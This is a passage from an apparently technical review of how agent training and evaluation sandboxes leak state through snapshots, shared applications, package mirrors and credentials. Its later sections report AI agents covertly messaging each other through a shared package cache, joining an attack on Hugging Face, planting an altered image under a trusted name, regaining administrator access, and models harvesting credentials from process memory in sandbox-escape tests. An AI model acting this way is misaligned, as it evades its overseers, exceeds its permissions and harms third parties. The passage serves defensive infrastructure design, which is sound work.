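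Random numbers have received the most attention. Two random-number generators with the same internal state produce the same sequence. The Linux kernel mixes timer readings and, where possible, hardware noise into its output. Firecracker's *random for clones* says that clones therefore read different bytes from the kernel, but leaves open whether the differences are large enough. Firecracker later added VMGenID, a virtual device that notifies a guest when it resumes from a snapshot. Linux has supported VMGenID since version 5.18 and uses the notification to give its generator a new starting value.

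That fixes only the kernel's generator. *#snapsafe* (2022), a session for kernel developers at the Linux Plumbers Conference, warned that all other generators and stored IDs stay identical after cloning. According to the slides for *#snapsafety* (2024), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, part of the difficulty is that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL have their own generators but no loop in which to check for the kernel's notice.

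This effect can be easy to overlook in training. Suppose a snapshot contains a Python test server that has already set its random seed. All eight attempts and every later episode on that task then get the same "random" test inputs. The episodes are still independent, but they all start with the same seed where the designer intended many, so the policy could learn to handle only those inputs. Some trainers may want identical inputs within a group because they make the attempts easier to compare. They can set the seed after each restore and change it between groups.

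Clones need the same current time, but a restored guest's clock can continue from the moment of the snapshot until something in the guest corrects it. Until then, a recently issued security certificate may appear not yet valid, and build tools that compare file times may skip necessary work.

A snapshot does not include the remote end of an open network connection, and a remote server cannot treat eight clones as the same client. Firecracker's *snapshot support* does not guarantee that a guest's network connections will work after it resumes, so AWS tells users to check them and reopen them if necessary. AWS also tells users to create IDs, secrets and random values only after a new microVM has started, and provides a hook (code that runs at that point) for replacing old ones. Whoever prepares the environment is responsible for doing this, and has to know about every such value in every program.

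### How faithfully three recent systems restore state

DeltaBox, Planarian and BunshinRL can each return an agent to an earlier point with both its files and its running processes. Dong and colleagues first released DeltaBox in May 2026. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, followed in September, and Huang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published BunshinRL in November. The systems cover different state, so they would treat the web-client example differently. This table follows from their designs and is not the result of a test:

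| What the agent changed | DeltaBox | Planarian | BunshinRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the repository | undone | undone | undone |
| Library or settings outside the repository | still there | undone | undone |
| Memory of the agent's process | restored | restored | restored |
| Row in a remote database | still there | undone if the proxy supports the request | still there |

DeltaBox modifies overlayfs so it can switch layers while programs have files open. To save a checkpoint, it makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. To roll back, it switches to the chosen checkpoint's layers. For memory, it usually keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts new processes from it with `fork`, a Linux call that lets two processes share memory until one of them writes to it. DeltaBox saves files and memory between the agent's actions, when nothing is half-written.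 After a rollback, it sends the process its next command only when both files and memory have been restored.

DeltaBox runs many attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel, a network proxy and the files outside the task repository. It does not save or restore any of these. Unless the operator also put the library's folder under DeltaBox's file system, the upgraded library would remain after a rollback, and other attempts running at the same time could import it.

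Dong and colleagues tested fidelity more directly than the other two groups. They ran 61 checks on the layer switching, including the handling of deleted files that a process still had open, and all passed. In a separate speed test, each new process had to read back and verify the 64 MiB of memory it had inherited. These are good tests of the state DeltaBox manages, but they do not address leaks through the state it shares.

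Planarian freezes the container, saves its processes with CRIU (a Linux tool that writes running processes to disk), and snapshots the container's whole file system. It also routes requests to remote services through a proxy, which so far supports SQL databases. The proxy stores the affected rows before each change so that a rollback can restore them, and it rejects requests it cannot reverse. The method assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If the database has no branching of its own, a forked sandbox cannot use the proxy, so eight parallel attempts could not all work with that database.

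Guo and colleagues designed Planarian for agents that backtrack after failed attempts, so after a rollback it supplies a summary of earlier attempts for the agent's context. A trainer who used Planarian to reset between episodes would have to turn the summary off, since it would carry information from earlier episodes into each new one.

Guo and colleagues also describe how a restore can produce the wrong memory. CRIU can save time by storing only the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint, and it matches processes by their ID numbers, which Linux reuses. If a process exits and a new one gets its number, a restore could combine the new process's changes with the old process's memory. CRIU guards against this by comparing start times, but this check forces a slow full save after every restore. Planarian adjusts the recorded checkpoint time so that restored processes pass the check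 and later ones fail it. The reasoning looks sound, but the evaluation does not compare restored memory with the original. It measures speed, task scores and overhead, which was 1 to 3% of completion time on system and database administration tasks.

BunshinRL copies a running container by briefly freezing it, recreating all its processes in a new container, and letting the two share memory and files until one of them writes. The copy includes the desktop the agent sees. Connections inside the workspace, such as one between a browser and a local web server, continue in each copy. BunshinRL closes connections to outside services, and each copy opens its own.

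BunshinRL also deliberately reuses state from earlier episodes. If a new episode begins with the same tool calls as an earlier one on the same task, the system skips those calls and supplies the workspace they produced. It can also run a predicted call early, while the model is still generating output. By the third pass through the training tasks, the two methods together covered 65% of tool calls. But if a web page loaded slowly in the first episode, later episodes that make the same calls will get that slow page too. Huang and colleagues at San Diego acknowledge that sharing such chance results can alter how training updates the policy.

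The evidence that the reuse is harmless comes from three training runs: one with neither method, one with early calls only, and one with both. The three runs had the same average reward in each of five passes through the tasks. This is a coarse test, because an average can stay the same while some episodes get an undeserved reward and others lose a deserved one. All three runs also copied containers the same way, so the comparison could not reveal an error in the copies.

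## Reused virtual machines and shared application processes

An agent using a web shop can change data in several places with one click. Adding a lamp to a cart writes a row to the site's database and may also update the login session, a cached page, and the cookies in the browser's profile (the folder where a browser keeps its settings and history). Other actions change the search index, a lookup table that the site builds from its database to speed up searches. A reset has to return all of these to their starting state together. If it restores only the database, the browser may still have a cookie for a cart that no longer exists, or a search may list a product that the reset removed.

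The applications are also large. WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, uses working copies of several sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. According to ServiceNow's *Environments*, the original images for four of these sites take up 20 to 155 GB each. ServiceNow made smaller versions of 5 to 34 GB, partly to speed up resets.

### How WebArena and OSWorld reset

WebArena runs its sites in Docker containers, so a user can restore a site by replacing its container. Under WebArena's instructions, users reset the sites after evaluating all 812 tasks rather than after each one, so an early task can affect a later one.

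*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that edits the user's profile text, which the next agent would find unless someone resets the site. The BrowserGym software restores the sites before it evaluates each new agent. Within one evaluation, it orders the tasks instead, using a graph of which ones must finish before others start. This limits WebArena to two to four tasks at a time, although the software can run 20 tasks in parallel on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a server.

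Ordering the tasks helps only with changes that the graph's designers expected. An agent that clicks the wrong button can change the site in a way that breaks a task shown as unrelated in the graph. Ordering also cannot give eight attempts at the same task the same starting state, so a trainer needs eight copies of the site or a reset between attempts.

WebArena's grading can miss such changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that it checks only the state relevant to the task. An agent that completes its task but also deletes an unrelated post can still pass, and the post stays deleted for later tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also say that WebArena clears state between runs, which matches WebArena's instructions only if a "run" is a pass through the whole benchmark.

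Some researchers accept this sharing within limits. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), which studies agents that adapt as they work, runs its agents through three rounds of web tasks and restores the sites only between rounds. This prevents changes from carrying over into later rounds, but tasks within a round still share the sites. The study restores the device before every phone task.

OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, resets more thoroughly because each task runs in a virtual machine. According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, the reset returns the machine to a saved snapshot and then runs the task's setup commands. Returning to the snapshot restores everything inside the machine, regardless of which programs the agent used.

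A virtual machine snapshot does not capture all the state that a task uses. OSWorld keeps downloaded task files in a cache folder on the host and checks there before downloading them again. If a developer corrects a file without renaming it, later episodes may start with the old version. Other tasks use Google Drive, whose contents a snapshot cannot restore. OSWorld provides no public test accounts because people using the same account at once would disrupt each other's resets and scores. A trainer who ran many virtual machines under one account would have the same problem.

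Restoring whole virtual machines is practical even in large training runs. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a pool of 2,000 reused OSWorld machines. Before each episode, their system restores the snapshot that the task specifies, and it resets the machine to a clean snapshot before returning it to the pool. The machines were busy more than 75% of the time on average, and waiting for rollouts did not hold up training.

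Restoring a desktop can still go wrong in ways a file check would miss. *OS-Wizard* (2026) removed the virtual graphics card because its state could not be restored reliably, and kept the screen's contents in the machine's ordinary memory. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) warns that if several machines share snapshot data that can change, restoring one machine may alter another already restored. Its system therefore gives each machine a full private copy of the disk and saved memory. If any restore fails, the system discards the whole pool and starts new machines.

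### Groundhog: restoring one process between calls

A cheaper method keeps a program running and resets only its memory. Alzayat, Mace and colleagues (2022), in *Groundhog*, developed this for serverless functions, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on request. Providers often reuse a function's container, so a bug can leak one customer's data into the next customer's result. Groundhog prevents this in four steps:

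1. It starts the function's process and makes a dummy call, so that the program loads what it needs.
2. It pauses the process and saves its memory and CPU registers.
3. During each real call, Linux marks every page of memory that the process changes.
4. After the call, Groundhog restores the marked pages, the registers and the memory layout. It holds back the next request until this is done.

The restore took a median of 3.7 milliseconds. In tests on 58 functions, a typical call changed only 3.3% of the process's memory pages, so there was little to copy back. The kernel records every changed page, so nobody has to list the program's variables.

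Groundhog depends on each process handling one call at a time and on functions not needing data from earlier calls. It does not undo writes to databases or other outside storage, and it does not let functions open arbitrary files or network connections. It can also skip the restore when consecutive callers trust each other. A trainer would have to turn this option off because all of its calls come from the same caller.

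### CUA-Sandbox: one application, many environments

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) lets many episodes use the same running application at once. Groundhog's method would not work here, because restoring the application's memory would erase the work of every other episode in progress. CUA-Sandbox instead gives each environment a state capsule, a private bundle of the data that its episode can change.

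The system needs a list of what belongs in the bundle. Developers draw up this "resource contract" for each family of tasks from the setup instructions, the data that the grader reads, and specifications of the application's state. It covers databases, user files, browser profiles, running services and display resources, and it assigns each item to one of three classes:

| Class of state | Examples | What the system does |
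|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | databases, files that users create | stores private changes over a shared read-only base |
| Derived | caches, search indexes | gives each environment a private area, and may rebuild the contents instead of copying them |
| Ephemeral | displays, temporary channels between programs | creates them again when the capsule becomes active |

If the system cannot safely separate a resource within a shared program, the environment gets its own private copy of that component.

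A binding table connects each environment to its capsule. Suppose environments A and B use the same web server, and A's agent adds a lamp to its cart. The request carries A's identity, so the table directs the database write to A's branch and the session lookup to A's sessions. Any background work the request starts must carry the same identity. Screenshots and grading also use A's bindings, so the grader inspects A's cart while B's cart stays empty. Desktop programs cannot easily switch between environments with every click, so the system binds a whole desktop session at a time.

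Each version of a capsule has a generation number. To reset A, the system moves it to a new generation:

1. **Freeze:** it stops accepting new requests for A.
2. **Drain:** it waits for A's current requests and background work to finish.
3. **Stage:** it prepares a clean database branch, clean sessions and everything else on the list.
4. **Publish:** when every part is ready, it switches A to the new generation in a single step and rejects any late request that carries the old number.

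B can keep working during the reset. If the reset fails, A's old generation stays active, so the trainer must confirm that the reset succeeded before starting another episode.

The drain step guards against writes that arrive after an episode has ended. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, demonstrated the problem by replaying fixed tool calls in pairs of runs. The first run requested a write, and a shared service applied it up to 250 milliseconds later. Of the 200 pairs, 150 had a delay above zero, and the late write changed the second run's result in all 150. It changed no results when each run had separate storage, or when the researchers waited for the write to finish and then restored and checked the value. The researchers chose the delays, so these counts do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. They also reviewed ten benchmarks' public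 documentation and found no account of how WebArena or OSWorld handles unfinished work.

Yan, Jiao and colleagues compared their protocol with switching directly to the new generation. In 100 stress trials, the direct switch always happened while requests were still running and always exposed a mixture of old and new state. With the full protocol, neither error occurred, and the system rejected all 100 requests sent during the freeze. This is strong evidence that the protocol prevents these errors, but only for resources that the system knows about.

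### What one missing resource does

Let Wᵢ be everything that environment i can write to. Environments are isolated from each other only if

Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ = ∅ for every i ≠ j,

which means that no two environments can write to the same place. Read-only data may still be common to all of them.

Suppose the contract for a shop lists the database, sessions, files and browser profile, but omits a cache of prices in the web server's memory. Then:

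- W_A = {database A, sessions A, files A, profile A, price cache}
- W_B = {database B, sessions B, files B, profile B, price cache}
- W_A ∩ W_B = {price cache}

The lamp costs $40 in both databases. A's task is to lower the price to $30, so the server updates database A and puts the new price in the cache. B's task is to report the lamp's price. The server finds $30 in the cache and shows it to B's agent, which answers "$30". The grader reads $40 from database B and scores the answer zero, although the agent reported what the page showed.

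Resetting A does not help. Its next episode gets a clean database with the price at $40, but the page still shows $30. If the task is again to lower the price to $30, the agent may conclude there is nothing to do and fail the task. The formula compares only different environments, but a reset also requires that two generations of the same environment share no writable state.

The system's readiness check would not reveal the mistake, because it confirms only that every listed resource has a binding. Copy-on-write storage catches writes to unlisted files, but this cache is in memory. The design rules require developers to separate such memory by environment or keep the component private, so a developer who knew about the cache could prevent the error. With ordinary containers, each environment has its own web server, so the cache is private even if nobody knows it exists. Groundhog would restore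 the cache but leave the changed price in the database.

### Speed and memory

Yan, Jiao and colleagues compared CUA-Sandbox with ordinary Docker-based environments, running eight environments at a time. They also used VisualWebArena, which extends WebArena to tasks with images.

| Benchmark | Throughput compared with Docker | Reduction in memory per environment |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2.22 times | 4.5 times |
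| VisualWebArena | 6.20 times | 9.2 times |
| OSWorld | 3.08 times | 3.2 times |

The VisualWebArena figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different measurements for the same setting. Those measurements work out to 4.3 times the throughput and a 1.7-fold reduction in memory. The other two rows agree with the appendix.

Resets sped up by a factor of only 1.03 on WebArena's shop, but the speedup reached 7.29 times on VisualWebArena's forum. Preparing a capsule also takes time, so sharing helps most where starting the application was the slow part.

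A further test separated the effect of sharing processes from that of copy-on-write storage. For eight environments, copy-on-write alone cut writable storage from 53.0 to 24.7 GiB but reduced the applications' memory only from 15.2 to 13.6 GiB. Adding shared processes cut memory to 3.2 GiB and barely changed storage. An operator short of disk space can therefore get most of the storage savings and avoid the risk in the price-cache example by using copy-on-write with a separate process for each environment.

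### Do the episodes start from the same state?

The training comparison is the best evidence that CUA-Sandbox does no large harm. The researchers collected 5,000 successful attempts by a larger model under each system and used them to train two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each copy then went through reinforcement learning under its own system, with 128 environments per update. Finally, the researchers evaluated both copies in the same way:

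| Benchmark | Success after training with Docker | Success after training with CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.93% | 13.05% |
| VisualWebArena | 27.03% | 27.03% |
| OSWorld | 25.48% | 26.04% |

On OSWorld, the reinforcement learning stage added 3.87 points with Docker and 3.88 with CUA-Sandbox. Using the same final evaluation for both is a good choice, because residue in the training environments could not directly raise the final scores. But average scores are as coarse a test here as they were for BunshinRL, and the comparison had only one trained model per system.

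The researchers also tested four existing models without further training. CUA-Sandbox scored higher than Docker in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers treat this as evidence that sharing preserves performance. But if only chance separated their scores, each system would score higher about half the time, and one or the other would win all twelve comparisons only about once in 2,000 tries. The results therefore suggest that the systems differ in some way that affects success.

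The largest gap was on OSWorld, where the model Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 24.40% with Docker and 34.39% with CUA-Sandbox. More than half of the gap came from tasks with professional software, where its success rate rose from 24.49% to 53.06%.

Leftover state is only one possible explanation. The researchers counted unresolved environment errors as failures, so Docker would score lower if its desktops crashed or timed out more often. The sandbox might also start episodes with a program already loaded or a setting already changed, which could make some tasks easier. Comparing the files, databases and screens at the start of each episode could distinguish these causes, but success rates cannot.

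Yan, Jiao and colleagues do not report a test in which one environment makes many kinds of changes and another checks whether any are visible. Their test of state outside the database used a read-only task, and their walkthroughs of a shopping cart and a shared document describe intended behaviour. They call for broader tests with tasks that change data, which would test the isolation condition directly.

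## Shared package caches and mirrors

The service that supplies software packages can break the isolation condition from the previous section, because sandboxes may be able to write to it even when every episode gets a new virtual machine. A reset restores the sandbox's files, memory and processes, but a package cache usually runs on another machine and serves many sandboxes at once. The cache saves time by keeping what earlier sandboxes downloaded, so emptying it after every episode would remove most of the benefit.

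Operators also run their own package services, including mirrors, for security. A mirror is a private copy of some or all of a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In a technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI explains that its research sandboxes installed software from internal mirrors instead of public registries. The company wanted to limit outside connections and make installation more reliable.

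### One package request

Suppose the agent from the web-client example upgrades the `requests` library with `pip`, Python's package installer. In a typical setup, the request goes through four steps:

1. `pip` requests the list of available versions from the internal mirror. If the mirror has no recent copy of the list, it fetches one from PyPI and keeps it for a set time.
2. `pip` chooses the newest version and looks for the file in its local cache, a folder in the agent's home directory.
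3. If the file isn't there, `pip` requests it from the mirror. If the mirror doesn't have it either, the mirror downloads it from PyPI and stores a copy.
4. `pip` saves the file in its local cache and installs the library.

The operator then resets the sandbox perfectly:

| What the request changed | After the reset | Effect on the next sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Installed library | old version restored | none |
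| `pip`'s local cache | restored, unless the operator mounted a shared folder there | none, or a saved copy from the shared folder |
| Package file on the mirror | still there | the same file arrives sooner |
| Version list on the mirror | still there until it expires | `pip` may choose an older version |

Downloading from the mirror leaves PyPI's packages unchanged, but if the mirror also accepts uploads from sandboxes, an agent can add a file that was never on PyPI, and later sandboxes can download it.

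Even a cached version list can make one attempt depend on another. Suppose the mirror keeps each list for an hour, and one attempt makes it fetch a new copy at 10:00. A new version of `requests` is released on PyPI at 10:05. An attempt at 10:10 still gets the old version, but would have got the new one without the 10:00 request. Two attempts at the same task can therefore use different software even when every agent behaves normally.

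Sandboxes also share the mirror's capacity. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek warn that an outage in a service such as a package mirror can make agents fail their tasks and so corrupt the rewards. DeepSeek runs several copies of each such service, and its network redirects traffic within seconds when one fails.

### What each kind of store can carry

The risk depends partly on who can change the store. A read-only store contains only what the operator put there. A cache filled on demand also saves whatever sandboxes download through it. A store that accepts writes lets sandboxes upload their own files.

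It also depends on how the store names its entries. Some names are labels, such as "the newest version of `requests`", which can later point to different contents just as an image tag can. Others are hashes, computed from the contents like an image digest. If a sandbox requests the file with hash h and receives a file x, it accepts x only if

H(x) = h,

where H is the hash function. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file that passes this check.

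| Store | Entries named by hash | Entries named by label |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | carries nothing between episodes | carries nothing between episodes, but an operator's update changes what later ones get |
| Filled by requests | may reveal what earlier sandboxes requested | may also supply outdated software, or altered software if an agent can mislead the cache |
| Accepts writes | can carry messages and new files, but cannot replace a known package | can carry messages, new files and altered packages |

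A hash protects the sandbox only if it comes from a trustworthy source, such as a file the operator built into the image, which an agent can't change by altering the mirror. If `pip` gets the hash from the mirror's own index, an agent that can edit both the package and the index can make them match. Hashes also don't prevent messages from being left in the mirror, because a file doesn't have to be a genuine package for someone to read a message in it.

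Agents can also pass messages through requests. If a cache keeps a record of each request that other agents can read, and the requester can choose part of what is recorded, one agent can leave text for another without an upload function.

### SWE-MiniSandbox's archives

*SWE-MiniSandbox* avoids most package requests during training by installing each task's dependencies once, beforehand. It then runs the task's tests on the reference solution. If they pass, it packs the Python environment, typically about 100 MB, into a compressed archive. Every sandbox unpacks its own copy, so an agent that upgrades the `requests` library changes only that copy.

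The archives for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, took up 89 GB, compared with 605 GB for container images. In the training runs, preparing an environment took about 24 seconds instead of about 89 seconds.

All sandboxes on a machine still share one Python installation. To keep the archives small, each environment links to this installation, which is stored outside the archive, and the system mounts it into every sandbox. Linux makes such a mount writable unless the operator sets it to read-only. An agent with permission to change files there could alter Python for every other sandbox on the machine, and unpacking a fresh archive would not undo the change.

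Reusing an archive also repeats any fault in it. The researchers graded the same patches with the official containers and with their own archives. Seven patches from one model and 11 from another passed with the archives but failed with the containers, and none did the reverse. Known setup problems explained all the differences. On nine tasks, for example, the researchers had chosen to ignore test failures that they could not easily fix. These tasks were part of an evaluation, but a similar fault in training could wrongly reward every attempt at the task.

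### DSec's access rules

DeepSeek's DSec platform lets the training framework decide which mirrors each task can use. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a sandbox can reach PyPI but not npm. Small programs in the kernel enforce these rules for each sandbox by checking the address, port and protocol of its network traffic. The framework can change the rules while a task is running, so it could allow installation during setup and block it before the agent starts working.

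This limits the number of shared stores an agent can reach, but two sandboxes with access to the same PyPI mirror still share whatever that mirror keeps. A filter that checks only addresses, ports and protocols also cannot tell a download from an upload to the same service. The mirror itself has to enforce that difference. (Agents at DeepSeek also searched permitted package services for existing solutions, which is a problem even when the mirror is read-only.)

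### The July 2026 case at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, an evaluation rather than a training run, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and intended them to work alone. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal copy of Artifactory, which Fortune (2026) describes as a "package registry cache proxy".

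Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them also took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

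The agents could write these messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so an operator who gives sandboxes "install-only" access cannot assume that the store is read-only. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see that others were installing packages even before anyone wrote a message.

Container resets did not remove the messages from Artifactory. Some containers reset while their agents were working, which returned the agents' memory to an earlier point. Other agents could then read messages that the agents who wrote them no longer remembered.

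The main message board was in one part of the cache, which contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files. The researchers' first inspection suggested that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary package use.

These figures are approximate because the researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI estimates that the part of the cache they studied contained at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory in that period. Even if the totals change, the contents of the cache leave little doubt that the sandboxes shared writable state.

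Agents also tried to pass on altered software. OpenAI found that one evaluation run had made the cache store an altered container image under a trusted image's name, but found no evidence that any other sandbox downloaded or ran it. Because the cache was filled by requests and a name could be reassigned to a different image, a sandbox that requested the trusted image by name could have received the altered one. If the sandbox had requested the image by its hash, the hash check should have rejected the altered version.

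### How long the messages lasted

The July board was not the first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the earlier events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. With the dates in OpenAI's technical report, the sequence is:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to Artifactory |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking for a missing file |
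| 13 May | Other agents begin to find such notes |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training another model, which also has access to Artifactory |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaces Artifactory with a fresh copy |
| 8 July | Agents in the evaluation start new message boards |
| 19 July | Agents from a different model find material that earlier agents left in the cache |
| 20 July | OpenAI disables the repositories that agents used for messages |

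OpenAI took the old service offline 54 days after the first note. In that time, messages could pass from one training run to another, and Willison writes that the model that was started on 11 June could benefit from what earlier models had left. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement, dated 26 June. In it, an agent discovers that agents with different tasks are already using Artifactory to help each other.

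The replacement erased the old messages by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the erasure as a side effect of rebuilding the service after a security problem. The people in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

The new boards lasted up to 12 days, and later agents found them too. Wijk and colleagues note that a group of agents rediscovered the main board after 13 July and adopted the earlier agents' method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation used the leftover material to regain administrator access to Artifactory, even though they ran on a different internal model from the earlier agents.

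The July messages mostly passed between agents running at the same time, so even a perfect cleanup between episodes would not have stopped them. The notes from May and June are closer to residue in the usual sense, because they could outlast the episodes and training runs that produced them.

Those earlier episodes appear to have happened during training, although Willison wondered whether OpenAI had meant evaluation. The technical report's main text places the note in a training run, but one line in its list of events describes the 12 May task as an evaluation. According to OpenAI's summary, the first message board arose during reinforcement learning in May and June. Communication between agents was turned off for many of those training environments.

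OpenAI also reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the behaviour and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. If so, the model kept what it had learned while the messages were there, even after replacing Artifactory removed them.

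The evidence is weaker for training than for the evaluation. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the training episodes, so this account comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI does not say in how many training episodes an agent read a message or received a higher reward because of one.

### Remedies and their costs

A read-only mirror lets agents install packages without changing what other agents receive. The operator has to choose the packages in advance, and an agent that needs a missing one may fail a task it could otherwise have solved. The operator also has to leave the mirror unchanged during a run, or attempts at the same task may get different package versions.

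Requests can change a mirror even when uploads are blocked, so blocking uploads does not make it read-only. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it removed a shared credential and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. A safer mirror would serve a fixed set of files and keep any record of requests where sandboxes cannot read it.

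The operator can also give each episode its own cache namespace, a separate area that no other episode can read or write. Agents can then install anything the public registry offers, but each episode has to download its own copy. Suppose a job starts 32,000 sandboxes, the largest number that DeepSeek reports, and each needs the same 200 MB of packages. A common cache would fetch 200 MB from the public registry, while 32,000 empty namespaces would fetch 6.4 TB. The operator can avoid most of this traffic by placing a small private area for each episode over a common read-only base, much like the layers of a container image.

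Each episode has to have its own namespace, because attempts at the same task could still exchange answers if they shared one namespace for the whole training run. The service must also be able to tell the sandboxes apart. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential, so that credential could not have distinguished them.

Frozen package sets remove the need for installation during an episode. The operator puts exact versions into an image or archive and checks their hashes. This makes attempts easy to compare, but it takes preparation and storage. *SWE-MiniSandbox* applied standard installation commands to 50,000 tasks and kept only the 20,000 or so that passed its checks. Agents trained with frozen packages also get less practice at finding and installing software, which may matter if they have to do it after training.

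Cutting off all network access, including access to internal services, gives the strongest protection. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July but could still reach Artifactory. Tasks that need a download become impossible without a network, and impossible tasks can cause other problems. The agent that left the note on 12 May was looking for a file that its sandbox could not reach. In the July evaluation, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Operators who remove network access should therefore check that every task can still be solved.

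After the July incident, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes and then removed their access to Artifactory. Its new rules let high-risk sandboxes use only a cached internet service, and only for workflows that need it. This leaves far fewer routes out of a sandbox. But the replacement is also a cache, so OpenAI still has to prevent one episode's requests from becoming visible to another.

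For ordinary coding tasks, a frozen package set with no network access is usually the best choice, since the operator knows in advance what the tests need. When choosing and installing packages is part of the task, a fixed read-only mirror lets the agent do most of that work with modest overhead. Private namespaces suit the smaller group of tasks where the agent needs packages that nobody can predict.

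## Credentials that outlast the job they were issued for

Many of the sandboxes in OpenAI's July incident used the same Artifactory credential, so resetting one sandbox could not change what the others could do with it. Most residue inside a sandbox can affect only the next episode there, but a credential also works outside the sandbox, and many services accept a token from anyone who presents it.

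The operator therefore has to delete the copies of the credential and also invalidate it. A reset only deletes copies, and it can miss some.

### Where copies can sit

Suppose a task needs a private software package, and the trainer gives the sandbox a download token that is valid for 24 hours. Whether a copy survives depends on where it is and how the operator resets the sandbox:

| Location | Cleaning the used container | Restoring a snapshot | Starting a new container |
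|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | goes when the processes end, unless the container's settings supply it again | returns if a saved process already had it | goes, unless the image or the pod's settings supply it |
| File in the home directory | goes only if the cleanup covers it | goes if the agent wrote it after the snapshot | goes, unless it is in the image or on a persistent volume |
| Image layer | stays | stays | stays until someone rebuilds the image |
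| Process memory | goes when the process ends | returns if the snapshot includes memory and the process already had it | goes |
| Cloud metadata service | still available | still available | still available |

A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts. If the agent launches a web server from a shell that has the token, the server keeps its own copy after the shell closes. A stray token can also be hard to find among the other variables. By default, Kubernetes gives new containers variables with the addresses of nearby services, which are not secret. Yan and colleagues estimate that this once added about 23,400 variables to each new container on Amazon's cluster, nearly all because of a separate fleet of agents.

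Command-line tools often save credentials in the home directory so that users don't have to enter them again. As the web-client example showed, `git reset` and `git clean` don't change that directory.

Tokens get into images when a builder needs one to install a private package. Deleting the token file in a later layer only hides it, so anyone who can download the image can still read the token. If the builder saved the token as an environment variable in the image, every container started from that image receives it.

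A program that has read the token may keep it in memory after someone deletes the file. On Linux, code running as root (the administrator account) can often read other processes' variables and memory through a folder called `/proc`, and Amazon's sandboxes run the model's code as root. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions of that model searched process memory and `/proc` for credentials. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes with useful files or credentials placed outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used such resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5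 models.

Cloud providers offer a metadata service at a fixed network address so that software can look up facts about the rented machine it runs on. If the operator has given the machine a role (a set of permissions in the cloud account), the service also issues temporary credentials for that role. A sandbox that can reach the service can request a new credential at any time, so it doesn't need a stored copy.

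### Why deleting the file is not enough

Suppose the episode starts at 10:00 and the agent saves the 24-hour token in its home directory. The agent finishes at 10:17, and the operator replaces the container. The file is gone, but the token still works for

max(0, expiry time − reset time),

which here is 23 hours and 43 minutes. That is long enough for 83 more episodes of the same length to run one after another.

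During that time, any copy of the token outside the sandbox still works. If the agent printed the token, it is in the platform's log of command output. If the agent wrote it into a repository file, the patch carries it to the grading sandbox. Finding every copy is difficult, so it is better to revoke the token, which means telling the service to reject it from then on.

Revoking a token does not always work immediately, because some services check only its signature and expiry time and accept it until it expires. An agent may also have used the token to create a second credential, which can remain valid after the operator revokes the first. Resetting sandboxes also would not have removed the leftover material that gave later agents administrator access to Artifactory at OpenAI.

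Sometimes a sandbox also outlasts its job. An early version of Amazon's service could lose track of a pod if the trainer cancelled its request while Kubernetes was creating the pod. In one stress test, 5,904 pods remained until Kubernetes cleaned them up at the end of the job, at least 4,181 more than the job's agents could have been using. If an operator revokes credentials only when deleting a pod, the credentials in these untracked pods stay valid. An expiry time limits how long they work, even if nobody knows the pod exists.

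### What Amazon's sandboxes could reach

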